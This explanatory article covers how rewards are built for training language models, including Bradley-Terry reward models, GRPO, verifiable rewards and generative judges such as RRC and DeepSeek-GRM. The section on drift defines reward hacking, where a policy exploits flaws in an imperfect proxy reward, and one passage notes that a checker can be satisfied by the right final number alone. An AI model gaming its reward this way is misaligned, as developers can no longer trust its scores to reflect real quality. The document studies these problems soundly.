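# Generative reward models and multi-objective rewards for language models

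## What does a reward do in training a language model?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it late in training. By then, a model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, a stage called pretraining, and has usually had some fine-tuning on example answers. A model with only pretraining continues a prompt instead of answering it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling act and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, which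 adds reinforcement learning and other later training to the same model, answers in two sentences.

The reward function is the rule or model that assigns the scores. Training does not reinforce qualities that the reward function does not measure, and it reinforces too strongly those that the function scores too highly. The choice of reward function therefore largely determines what reinforcement learning can do for a model.

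Two families of methods are meant to make rewards cover more kinds of task. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a verdict on a response, usually after some written reasoning, and the verdict becomes the score. Multi-objective methods combine several scores, such as those for correctness, safety and length. Both grew out of a simpler setup in which each response gets a single number, and most of their vocabulary comes from it.

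### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Each round of training starts with a prompt from a set of many thousands. The policy generates several responses, which differ because it draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed. The reward function scores each response. A program called the optimiser then adjusts the policy's internal parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The slightly altered policy then responds to the next prompts. According to Lambert, such runs last thousands or even millions of batches.

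The update multiplies the direction that would make a given response more probable by a number for how good the response was. A positive number moves the parameters in that direction, a negative number moves them the opposite way, and zero means the response has no effect.

In this process, the policy receives scores for its own attempts but no example answers, so it can only build on things it already does at least occasionally. The scores are also sparse. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the usual outcome-level reward as zero at every token except the last. A 2,000-token response that goes wrong at token 900 therefore receives a single number that doesn't show where the mistake is.

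### Learning a score from human comparisons

In early work on language models, the scores came indirectly from people. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), human labellers picked the best of four responses to an input. The researchers trained a second model to predict those choices, then used it to score the policy's responses. The second model is useful here because training requires far more scores than people could supply while it runs.

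OpenAI applied the method to general instructions with its InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers and, to provide data for the reward model, ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

From such pairs developers build a scalar reward model: a model that outputs one number for a response and writes nothing. They take a language model and attach a small layer with a single output to its final internal state. The formula that connects this output to human choices is the Bradley–Terry model of preference. It assumes that each response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. With the strengths written as exponentials of the scores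 a and b, this becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If A scores 1 more than B, the reward model predicts that a labeller would prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1) ≈ 1 / 1.37 ≈ 73%. The probability is 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3.

Training uses this formula to fit the model's scores to the labellers' choices. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred response 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. To reduce the loss, the optimiser raises the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

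Lambert points out that only differences between scores matter here, since adding the same constant to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged. Each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so the scores would fit the data just as well if every response to one particular prompt scored 5 points higher. A score of 2 for a poem therefore need not mean the same thing as a score of 2 for a piece of medical advice.

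The comparisons are also noisy. In the 2022 work, labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The researchers split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. These models predicted the unseen group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the labellers who had supplied the training data. The figures are old, from reward models of the GPT-3 generation, but they show that the reward is an estimate of what a particular group of people would tend to prefer.

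### From scores to updates

A raw reward is hard to interpret without a point of comparison, because 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Most algorithms therefore convert rewards into advantages, which measure how much better a response scored than its comparison group, and use those to update the policy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm, gets its point of comparison from an additional network that predicts the expected reward. That network is typically about as large as the policy, so storing and training it takes a lot of memory and compute.

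*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on mathematical language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper way. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares them with each other:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four responses to a maths problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes every token of the first and fourth responses more probable and every token of the second and third less probable. Some software computes the standard deviation by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which changes the advantages to ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) says the estimate depends on this convention,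 the size of the group and the diversity of its rewards, among other things. Groups are larger than four in practice. The 2024 DeepSeek run, for example, drew 64 responses per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions.

Subtracting the group's mean reward suits a Bradley–Terry reward model because the model learns only the differences between rewards for the same prompt. The subtraction removes any constant that the model adds to every reward for that prompt and leaves those differences unchanged.

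Dividing by the standard deviation can make small differences in reward count as much as large ones. Rewards of 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 and 0.51 give the same advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, namely +1, −1, −1 and +1, so a difference of 0.02 affects the policy as much as the difference between right and wrong. A correct response also gets a larger advantage when correct responses are rarer. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct response gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four responses earn the same reward, whether all are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Lambert describes a variant that leaves out the division, because dividing gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. The drawback is that the variant also removes this extra weight from hard problems with one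 success among many failures, which may be especially worth learning from.

### The penalty for drift

A policy that chased reward and nothing else could wander a long way from the model it started as. Most set-ups therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model and charge the policy for moving away from it. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write the whole objective in one line, which in words is:

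average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. For a single response, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting model. If β is 0.05 and a response has become 1,000 times as probable, the logarithm is 6.9 and the penalty is about 0.35, a third of the difference between a right and a wrong answer when rewards are 1 and 0. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. The InstructGPT work subtracted the penalty from the reward token by token, whereas *DeepSeekMath* put it in the loss instead, where it does not complicate the calculation of the advantages.

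A reward function is nearly always a stand-in for what the developers want. Overoptimisation means training so hard on an imperfect reward that its score keeps rising while real quality falls. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in it rather than by doing the task well. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes this more specific by saying that hacking occurs when the optimised policy earns less true reward than a base policy. This definition is narrower than ordinary usage because it excludes a policy that exploits a flaw but still ends up better than the base policy.

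Learned rewards are prone to both problems because they are learned from a finite set of examples. As training changes the policy, its responses move away from those examples and, as Pan and colleagues put it, the reward model has to extrapolate rather than interpolate. The drift penalty keeps the responses closer to the examples, but it penalizes a move towards better answers as much as a move towards nonsense.

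### Rewards that a program can compute

Some tasks can be rewarded without predicting a human preference. A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes, for example by comparing the response with a known answer or running a test suite. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a typical rule, which gives 1 if the response's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The rest of the training loop stays the same, and the rewards in the GRPO example above could have come from such a program.

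Lambert gives two examples. In the first, a policy must find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It writes out its reasoning and puts the final answer in a marked box, and a short script compares the contents of the box with 77. In the second, the policy writes a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the checker runs it on inputs with known outputs. Some developers give a reward of 1 only if every test passes, and others give credit in proportion to the tests passed. Lambert belonged to the team that coined "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The team had first planned to call it learning from ground truth, but chose "verifiable" because a programming task has no single true answer, and a checking function can accept different correct solutions.

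OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use this kind of training successfully on a large scale, in late 2024 and early 2025, and the rest of the industry soon followed. A checker is appealing because it applies the same standard no matter how many responses it grades, and it has no preferences for the policy to exploit. However, it may test only a small part of a response. The script that looks for 77 gives full marks to any response with 77 in the box, regardless of how the policy reached that answer.

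### Three prompts

The limits of both kinds of reward show up when very different requests sit in the same training run.

| Prompt | What a program can score | What one learned number offers |
|---|---|---|
| "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" | Whether the answer is 77 | A guess at something that needs no guessing |
| "My two-year-old has had a fever since last night. Should I take her to hospital?" | Length, or whether certain words appear | A blend of accuracy, urgency, caution and clarity, in unknown proportions |
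| "Write a short poem about a goldfish." | The number of lines, perhaps the rhymes | The typical taste of the labellers |

The program is clearly the better reward for the maths problem. A scalar reward model might well score a fluent solution that ends in 79 above a clumsy one that ends in the correct answer, 77, and the policy would then learn fluency rather than correctness. But the program is almost useless for the poem, because a poem can have the right number of lines and still be terrible. The reward model's score does respond to quality, though training on it pushes every poem towards whatever the labellers tended to like.

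The medical question is the hardest of the three. Answers to it can be factually right or wrong, so taste is not a reliable guide, but there is no reference answer for a script to match. Suppose one response is accurate but leaves the warning signs to its sixth paragraph, and another opens with the warning signs but gets a dose wrong. A scalar reward model might score them 1.2 and 1.4. A developer couldn't tell from those scores that the second response contains a dangerous error, or how much burying the warning signs lowered the first response's score. To make accuracy count for more, the developer would have to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model.

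Generative reward models address the problem of judging a response when there is no answer to check it against. They often use a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good response to the prompt. Pursuing several competing aims at once is a separate problem, and it requires a way to combine scores.

Either problem can occur alone. A developer who cares only about how good a poem is has just the first problem, while one who wants code that passes its tests and runs quickly has just the second, because a program can measure both goals. Advice about a feverish child involves both problems, and progress on one does not solve the other. Even with a judge that rated accuracy and clarity perfectly, the developer would still have to decide how much clarity to give up for a little more accuracy.

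The InstructGPT researchers ran into the second problem in 2022. When a user asks for something harmful, the helpful response and the harmless one differ. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, they put helpfulness to the user first during training, so the single score that trained the policy reflected that priority. They left the harder design decisions to future work. For the final evaluations, they told the labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because those were what they cared about.

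## How does a written judgement become a reward?

A generative reward model may write several paragraphs about a response, but the optimiser needs a number. There are several ways to convert the judgement into one, and some of them can turn an accurate judgement into an uninformative reward.

How a written judgement becomes a reward depends largely on whether the judge (the language model that writes the verdict) sees one response or two. In pointwise judging, it rates a single response, and the rating can serve directly as that response's reward. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, gives the example "The score of this response is 3 out of 5". In pairwise judging, the judge reads two responses to the same prompt and names the better one, as in the survey's example "Response 1 is better than Response 2". Developers then need a further step to turn that verdict into a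 reward for each response.

### The probability of a "Yes"

Before a language model outputs a token, it computes a probability for every token it could output. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" about solutions to maths problems, and used the probability of "Yes" as each solution's score. This score can distinguish between two solutions that would both receive the answer "Yes", such as one with a probability of 0.9 and another with 0.6.

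With this change alone, the judge did about as well as a conventional classifier with a single output, or slightly better. It improved more when it wrote a step-by-step check of the solution before answering. In one problem, Tim replaces a $60 cable package with one streaming service at $10 and two more at $10 each, with 20% off the pair. The solution counted the pair as $8 instead of $16, so it gave his saving as $42 instead of $34. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative judge worked out the correct price of the pair in its written check, and its score for the solution, averaged over 32 such checks, was 0.0015.

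Zhang and colleagues tested their judges by best-of-N selection, in which a fixed model produces N solutions and the one the judge scores highest counts as its answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%. The judge's lead over the classifier was much smaller than this gain. On college mathematics, for instance, the judge's selections solved 56.1% of problems and the classifier's solved 53.0%. The researchers did not train a policy on these scores and left reinforcement learning to future work. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) later used a judge's confidence as the reward in reinforcement learning across a range of subjects, where the judge compared each response with a reference answer.

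### Written scores and scored critiques

A judge can also write its score as a number, say from 1 to 5. This is simple, but the scale is coarse. If every response in a GRPO group gets a 4, the policy learns nothing from them.

The probabilities a judge assigns to the possible scores can separate responses that receive the same written score. Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the scores 3, 4 and 5 for one poem, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for another. The most likely score is 4 for both poems, but the probability-weighted averages are 4.2 and 3.8. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the most likely score with the average across a range of judges and settings, and the average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases.

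*Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) combines a written critique with a scalar reward model. The model first writes a critique of the response. A layer with a single output, like the one in an ordinary scalar model, then computes a score from the prompt, the response and the critique. The researchers fitted this score, which is not a word probability, to preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula.

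On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, writing the critique first raised accuracy over ordinary scalar models by 4.65 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points for one with 70 billion. When the models had to choose the best of 16 responses to harder prompts, the chosen responses' win rate against a fixed opponent rose by only 1.84 and 0.89 points, respectively. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct labelled the training pairs, wrote the example critiques and judged these final contests, so the win-rate gains partly measure agreement with that model.

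### Comparing two responses

Pairwise judges can use token probabilities too. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gave its judge a prompt, two responses and an instruction to return "A" if the first response was better and "B" if the second was. The probability of "A" measures how strongly the verdict favours the first response.

This is closer to a scalar reward model than it looks. A language model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. With only two options, the probability of "A", or P(A), follows from the raw scores of the two tokens, z_A and z_B, by the Bradley–Terry formula. Wang and colleagues also used label smoothing, a technique that assigns a small share ε of each training label to the wrong answer. They showed that the loss for a pair in which A is better then becomes:

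loss = −log P(A) + ε × (z_A − z_B)

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalises large gaps. With the chosen setting of ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at P(A) = 0.9, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2, so training discourages near-certainty.

A scalar model scores each response separately, whereas this kind of judge produces both raw scores from the two responses together. A response's score can therefore depend on the response it is paired with. This means the judge can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which a scalar model cannot do.

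Pairwise judges are also sensitive to the order of the responses. Pan and colleagues list this position bias among the known faults of AI judges, along with self-preference bias, a model's tendency to favour its own text. The usual remedy is to judge each pair twice, swapping the order, and average the scores. If a response gets 0.8 when shown first and 0.5 when shown second, its average is 0.65. When the two verdicts directly contradict each other, the average is near 0.5, which is reasonable because the preference depended on the order.

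Each response still needs its own reward. For each prompt, GRAM uses a language model to generate one reference response, then compares every other response with it. The reward is the probability that the judge prefers the new response to the reference, averaged over both orders of presentation. It runs from 0 to 1, and its usefulness depends on the reference. If the reference is very weak, nearly every response will score close to 1, so the reward will barely distinguish between them.

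*GRAM* also compared scalar and generative models trained on the same 400,000 preference pairs. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the base, the scalar version was more accurate on new pairs from the same source, at 69.3% against 66.8%. On RewardBench, whose prompts came from other sources, the generative version was more accurate, at 80.0% against 74.1%. Neither version wrote any reasoning, so reasoning cannot explain the generative model's advantage on unfamiliar material.

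### Why reasoning pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1

Reasoning before the verdict improves many judges, but it can make the probability of the verdict token a poor reward. Suppose a judge compares two answers, A and B, about a feverish child, and writes that A gets a dose wrong and B is therefore safer. The verdict token "B" is then almost certain, because any other verdict would contradict the reasoning.

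The uncertainty has moved from the final token to the reasoning. On another run, the same judge's reasoning might focus on the second answer's buried warning signs and end with "A". If the reasoning favours "A" in seven runs out of ten, a single run will almost always give a reward near 1 or 0 rather than 0.7. Averaging many runs gives a reward close to 0.7, which is why the 32 checks per solution in *Generative Verifiers* were useful, but each run requires another round of written reasoning.

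*RRC* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) measured the effect in a pointwise judge that reasoned first. Only 11.7% of the judge's probabilities fell between 0.1 and 0.9, with 42.3% below that range and 46.0% above it. GRPO then magnifies the small differences between scores. Four responses with scores of 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996 get advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, even though these gaps may be mostly noise.

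The comparison of judges' score distributions supports this. When researchers used the average score, judges that answered without reasoning were more accurate than those that reasoned first in 30 of 40 cases. But an average can still work as a reward when the judge reasons first. *GRAM-R²* (2025) describes a judge that does this and supplies an average probability as the reward. In PPO training with that judge, a separate measure of quality improved consistently.

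### Counting wins instead

Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC) discards the probabilities and keeps only the verdicts. A comparison of a scalar and a generative reward model motivated this method. Both models started from the same Llama model and learned from HelpSteer3, a set of about 40,500 human preferences, but the generative model also learned from the written explanations in the data.

The generative model clearly outperformed the scalar model on two benchmarks that test whether a judge picks the better of two responses. Most of that lead disappeared when each model supplied the rewards for training an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, with the token probability as the generative model's reward. On AlpacaEval2, which measures how often a policy's responses beat those of a reference model, the policy trained with the scalar model scored 30.5% and the one trained with the generative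 model scored 31.4%. With larger reward models the scores were 33.2% and 35.8%, but the larger generative model produced the worse policy on three of the five benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues blame a mismatch between the judge's training, which taught it to compare responses, and the training loop, which requires an absolute score. In their first alternative, self-competitive ranking, the judge compares every pair of responses in a GRPO group, and each response's reward is its number of wins.

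Take four poems about a goldfish. The judge compares all six pairs, and the poems finish with 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins. The mean is 1.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.12, so the advantages are:

- 3 wins: (3 − 1.5) / 1.12 ≈ 1.34
- 2 wins: (2 − 1.5) / 1.12 ≈ 0.45
- 1 win: (1 − 1.5) / 1.12 ≈ −0.45
- 0 wins: (0 − 1.5) / 1.12 ≈ −1.34

The scores of 0.999 to 0.996 produced these same advantages. The numbers are no finer than before, but each step between poems is now based on actual verdicts.

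In self-competitive ranking, win counts probably don't reflect how much better one response is than another, though the researchers argue that they do. Whenever the verdicts on four poems form a consistent order, the win counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0, so one excellent poem and three terrible ones get the same set of advantages as four poems of nearly equal quality.

### Votes and cycles

A judge that reasons can reach different verdicts on different runs, so RRC can sample several verdicts for each pair and take the majority. The main experiments with voting used eight. RRC places the two responses in the "A" and "B" slots at random, which evens out position bias over many comparisons but not within one. The repeated queries use identical inputs. If the order of the responses is also the same, all eight votes share the same bias and taking the majority cannot correct it.

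Votes can still form a cycle. Suppose poem A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. Each poem has one win, so all three rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing. RRC looks for the order that contradicts the fewest votes, an approach known as the Kemeny rule. It uses a shortcut that settles the most lopsided pairs first:

1. A goes above B, because their margin of 6 votes is the largest.
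2. B goes above C, with a margin of 4.
3. These two decisions already place A above C, so the 5–3 result for C loses its effect.

The final order A, B, C contradicts 8 of the 24 votes, fewer than any other order. In the experiments, leaving out this repair lowered AlpacaEval2 scores by 0.6 points with the smaller reward model and by 1.9 with the larger.

### Anchors and the cost of judging

The second alternative, anchor-guided ranking, compares each response with a fixed set of other responses to the same prompt, called anchors. A response that beats six of eight anchors gets a reward of 6. The rewards can reflect how much two responses differ in quality, since several anchors may fall between a good response and a bad one, while two similar responses can get equal rewards.

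A frozen reference policy writes the anchors before training begins. If the current policy wrote them, they would improve as it did, and the same response would earn less later in training. But once a policy beats all of the fixed anchors every time, its responses all earn the same reward. Eight or sixteen anchors gave most of the benefit, and results levelled off or dipped slightly at 256.

Comparing all pairs among m responses takes m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, a number that grows with the square of m. Wang and colleagues, who present anchors as the more efficient method, give this formula but mistakenly put the computation for all pairs at the order of m log m. Sorting algorithms need only about m log m comparisons because they skip most pairs, but this works only if the verdicts are consistent.

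Anchors need m × n calls to the judge, where n is the number of anchors. The main experiments used eight responses and eight anchors:

| Responses per prompt | All pairs | Eight anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 32 |
| 8 | 28 | 64 |
| 17 | 136 | 136 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 512 |

At the size used in the experiments, anchors took more than twice as many calls. With eight votes per comparison, the totals rise to 224 calls without anchors and 512 with them. Anchors need fewer calls only when the group has more than 17 responses, or when a group of eight is compared with three or fewer anchors.

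Training nevertheless took less time with anchors, at a reported 10.6 hours against 13.2 for comparing all pairs. The researchers reduced the overhead of anchors by generating them in advance, but that cannot explain the difference, because the all-pairs method has no anchors to generate. Anchors may be faster because each response can be compared with them as soon as it is finished, while an all-pairs comparison has to wait for the other responses.

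### What RRC gained

The results below are for the larger reward models, training a policy that reasons before it answers.

| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard V2 | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Scalar model's score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Token probability after reasoning | 35.8 | 7.8 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Token probability without reasoning | 35.1 | 8.0 | 52.9 | 43.6 |
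| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

The strongest version of RRC, with anchors and eight votes, reached 41.3% on AlpacaEval2 and 11.2% on Arena-Hard V2, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The better of the two probability rewards on each benchmark reached 35.8% and 8.0%, respectively. The advantage was smaller for a policy that answered without reasoning, where the best version of RRC reached 35.2% on AlpacaEval2 and the best probability reward reached 32.5%.

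Language models judged the responses on both benchmarks. The researchers replaced the standard GPT-4 judge with GPT-4o and used GPT-5 as the final evaluator, so their scores are not directly comparable with published ones. They selected each policy's checkpoint by applying the AlpacaEval2 procedure to a separate set of 500 prompts. No human rated the responses, and part of the gain could reflect preferences the reward model shares with the evaluators.

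The other two benchmarks in the table have known answers, so they offer a check on that. MATH-500, a set of competition problems, supports the result: training on wins against anchors scored higher than training on either probability reward, even without voting. MMLU-Redux, which tests general knowledge, supports the result less strongly. Training with probability rewards lowered the score from the starting policy's 55.4% to between 51% and 53%, and much of RRC's advantage there comes from avoiding this loss.

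RRC also calls the judge more often than a single comparison with a reference does, and the extra calls alone might explain its better results. Wang and colleagues tested this with the smaller reward models by giving the probability method the same number of calls. It reached 32.8% on AlpacaEval2 with majority voting and 30.1% with averaged probabilities, while RRC reached 36.4% by counting wins within the group and 35.8% by counting wins against anchors. More calls were evidently not enough to match RRC. But the researchers did not report a run that averaged probabilities over the same eight anchors, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from counting wins and how much from having several opponents instead of one.

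## How are generative reward models trained?

A reward based on a judge's verdicts can be no more accurate than those verdicts. The quickest way to get a judge is to prompt an ordinary chat model to compare two responses. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with two fairly small models on seven benchmarks that measure how often a judge picks the better response. Qwen3-4B averaged 62.9% and Gemma3-12B averaged 63.1%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random between two responses.

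Developers can also fine-tune the model to imitate written judgements. Li and colleagues did this with 12,000 human critiques from HelpSteer3, the dataset used in the RRC experiments. Gemma3-12B's score rose to 65.2%, but Qwen3-4B's fell to 61.4%. Even on new HelpSteer3 examples, Qwen3-4B gained less than 0.2 points. Imitation raises the probability of every token in the example, so a model can reduce its loss by learning how critics write, even if its verdicts don't improve.

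Human critiques are expensive, so many developers have a stronger model write the examples. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet pairs of responses with the better one marked, and asked them to explain why it was better. About 8,700 of these explanations were enough to teach a judge to reason before giving its verdict. The researchers warn that judges with only this training often overfit to patterns in the examples. The judge also learns from arguments written to support a verdict that the stronger model had already been given.

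### Rewarding correct verdicts

When a judge is trained with reinforcement learning, the judge is the policy. Each training example has a request, two responses and a label for the better one. The judge writes several judgements of the pair, a program compares each verdict with the label, and GRPO makes the correct judgements more probable. In RM-R1, a verdict that matches the label gets a reward of 1, and anything else gets −1.

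Comparing the judge's choices with the labellers' gives the judge a verifiable reward even when the task it judges, such as writing a poem, has none. A program can check whether the judge chose the same poem as the labellers without having to grade the poems itself.

In the comparison by Li and colleagues, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts and valid formatting reached 65.9% with Qwen3-4B and 67.4% with Gemma3-12B. Both results beat prompting and imitation. Part of the advantage may come from more data, because reinforcement learning could use all 60,000 labelled pairs, while imitation could use only the 12,000 with human critiques.

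### Principles, critiques and scores in DeepSeek-GRM

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM from Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. It produces a judgement in three steps:

1. It writes principles, which are criteria for this particular request, each with a percentage weight.
2. It writes a critique of each response against the principles.
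3. It gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

The researchers call this pointwise judging, although the judge usually reads all the responses together. It can also score a single response.

The researchers first tested whether principles help at all. On a difficult part of RewardBench, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles of its own. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when they kept only principles that had led to correct scores. With these filtered principles, the original Gemma-2-27B improved from 59.1% to 68.0%. Nobody could use this filter in practice, because it requires the correct answers to the test questions. But the result suggested that a judge would improve if it learned to write better principles.

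Training has two stages. In the first, a larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote three judgements for each example. The researchers threw out judgements that did not give the labelled best response the highest score, and dropped examples where all three judgements were right because they were too easy. They also collected judgements written with a hint naming the best response. Some of these hinted judgements took shortcuts in their critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma-2 on about 186,000 of the surviving judgements, mixed with over a million ordinary instruction examples. Average accuracy after this stage was 68.8% with the instruction examples and 63.3% without them.

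The second stage is reinforcement learning on 237,000 examples. A judgement earns 1 if it gives the labelled best response the highest score, with no ties, and −1 otherwise. The researchers needed a fairly strong drift penalty, with β at 0.08, because with smaller values the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of prompt, including ordinary chat.

### Summing and filtering judgements

Whole-number scores from 1 to 10 often tie. DeepSeek-GRM gets a finer scale by judging the same responses several times and adding up the scores. Each run can produce different principles, and the responses are shuffled to limit position bias. With 32 judgements, a response's total can take any of 289 values, from 32 to 320.

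One of the published examples is a programming exercise about a number sequence. Response 2 is correct, while response 1 adds an extra term to a formula and returns 11 where the answer is 8. The judge scored them three times:

| Judgement | Response 1 | Response 2 | Filter's rating of the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | −15.8 |
| Second | 5 | 9 | 1.3 |
| Third | 7 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | |

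In the first judgement, the critique wrongly found a mistake in the correct program. The other two outvoted it.

The ratings in the last column come from a second model, the meta RM. It is a scalar reward model that reads the request, the responses and the judgement, and outputs a number for how likely the judgement is to be correct. Liu and colleagues trained it on judgements they had marked as correct or incorrect. DeepSeek-GRM normally keeps the better-rated half of its judgements and sums only their scores. Dropping the first judgement here would leave totals of 12 and 19.

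The researchers measured average accuracy on four sets of tests: RewardBench, RMB and two parts of a benchmark called PPE.

| How DeepSeek-GRM reached its scores | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One judgement, always taking the most probable token | 69.9% |
| One judgement, with random sampling | 67.9% |
| Sum of 8 | 70.6% |
| Sum of 32 | 71.0% |
| Sum of the best-rated 4 of 8 | 72.0% |
| Sum of the best-rated 16 of 32 | 72.8% |

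The paper reports a gain of 4.9 points from sampling and filtering, but this compares the last row with a single randomly sampled judgement. A developer who wanted only one judgement would take the most probable tokens, and the gain over that baseline is 2.9 points. Summing 32 judgements without the filter gains only 1.1 points over the same baseline.

Reinforcement learning helped mainly when several judgements were combined. With one random judgement, the fine-tuned judge scored 67.8% before reinforcement learning and 67.9% after. With eight judgements combined, the scores were 69.3% and 70.6%.

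### Where the scalar model still wins

Liu and colleagues also trained a Bradley–Terry scalar model from Gemma-2-27B on compatible data.

| Benchmark | Scalar model | DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 81.7% | 86.0% | 90.4% |
| PPE, human preferences | 68.3% | 64.7% | 67.2% |
| PPE, correct answers | 66.7% | 59.8% | 63.2% |
| RMB | 57.9% | 69.0% | 70.3% |
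| Average | 68.6% | 69.9% | 72.8% |

The scalar model did better on both parts of PPE, even against 32 filtered judgements. Its RewardBench figure may also be too low. Its separate scores for chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning average 87.1%, which the paper gives as the overall figure for a different baseline. If the paper swapped the two overall figures, the scalar model's average across all four benchmarks would be 70.0%, the same as a single judgement from DeepSeek-GRM, and the lead for filtered sampling would shrink to 2.8 points.

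DeepSeek-GRM's weakness is checking whether an answer is right. On one set of coding problems it was correct 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing, while the scalar model reached 68.8%. With the known answers supplied, its accuracy on the PPE correctness tests rose from 59.8% to 91.6%. It could evidently compare a response with a reference, but often could not work out the answer without one.

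The researchers also argue that extra sampling can replace a larger model. On RewardBench, 32 unfiltered judgements from the 27-billion-parameter judge together scored 88.5%, and one judgement from a 671-billion-parameter version scored 88.4%. However, the larger version had no reinforcement learning and much less fine-tuning data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The researchers left training a policy on DeepSeek-GRM's scores to future work. They name the computation required for written judgements as an obstacle to large-scale use.

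### What RM-R1 and J1 change

RM-R1 addresses the weakness on questions that have a correct answer. Its judge first classifies each request as "chat", which includes safety questions, or "reasoning", which includes maths and code. For chat requests, it writes a weighted rubric, justifies its choice of criteria and compares the responses against them. For reasoning requests, it solves the problem before evaluating the responses. Its solution in effect serves as a reference answer, which helps only if the solution is correct.

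The model gives a pairwise verdict instead of separate scores. Chen and colleagues tried two starting points for the reinforcement learning: ordinary chat models fine-tuned on the 8,700 explanations, and models that DeepSeek had already trained on 800,000 examples to reason. At 32 billion parameters, the version built on a chat model averaged 81.2% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, and the version built on a DeepSeek model averaged 81.5%. The best scalar model in their comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 78.8%.

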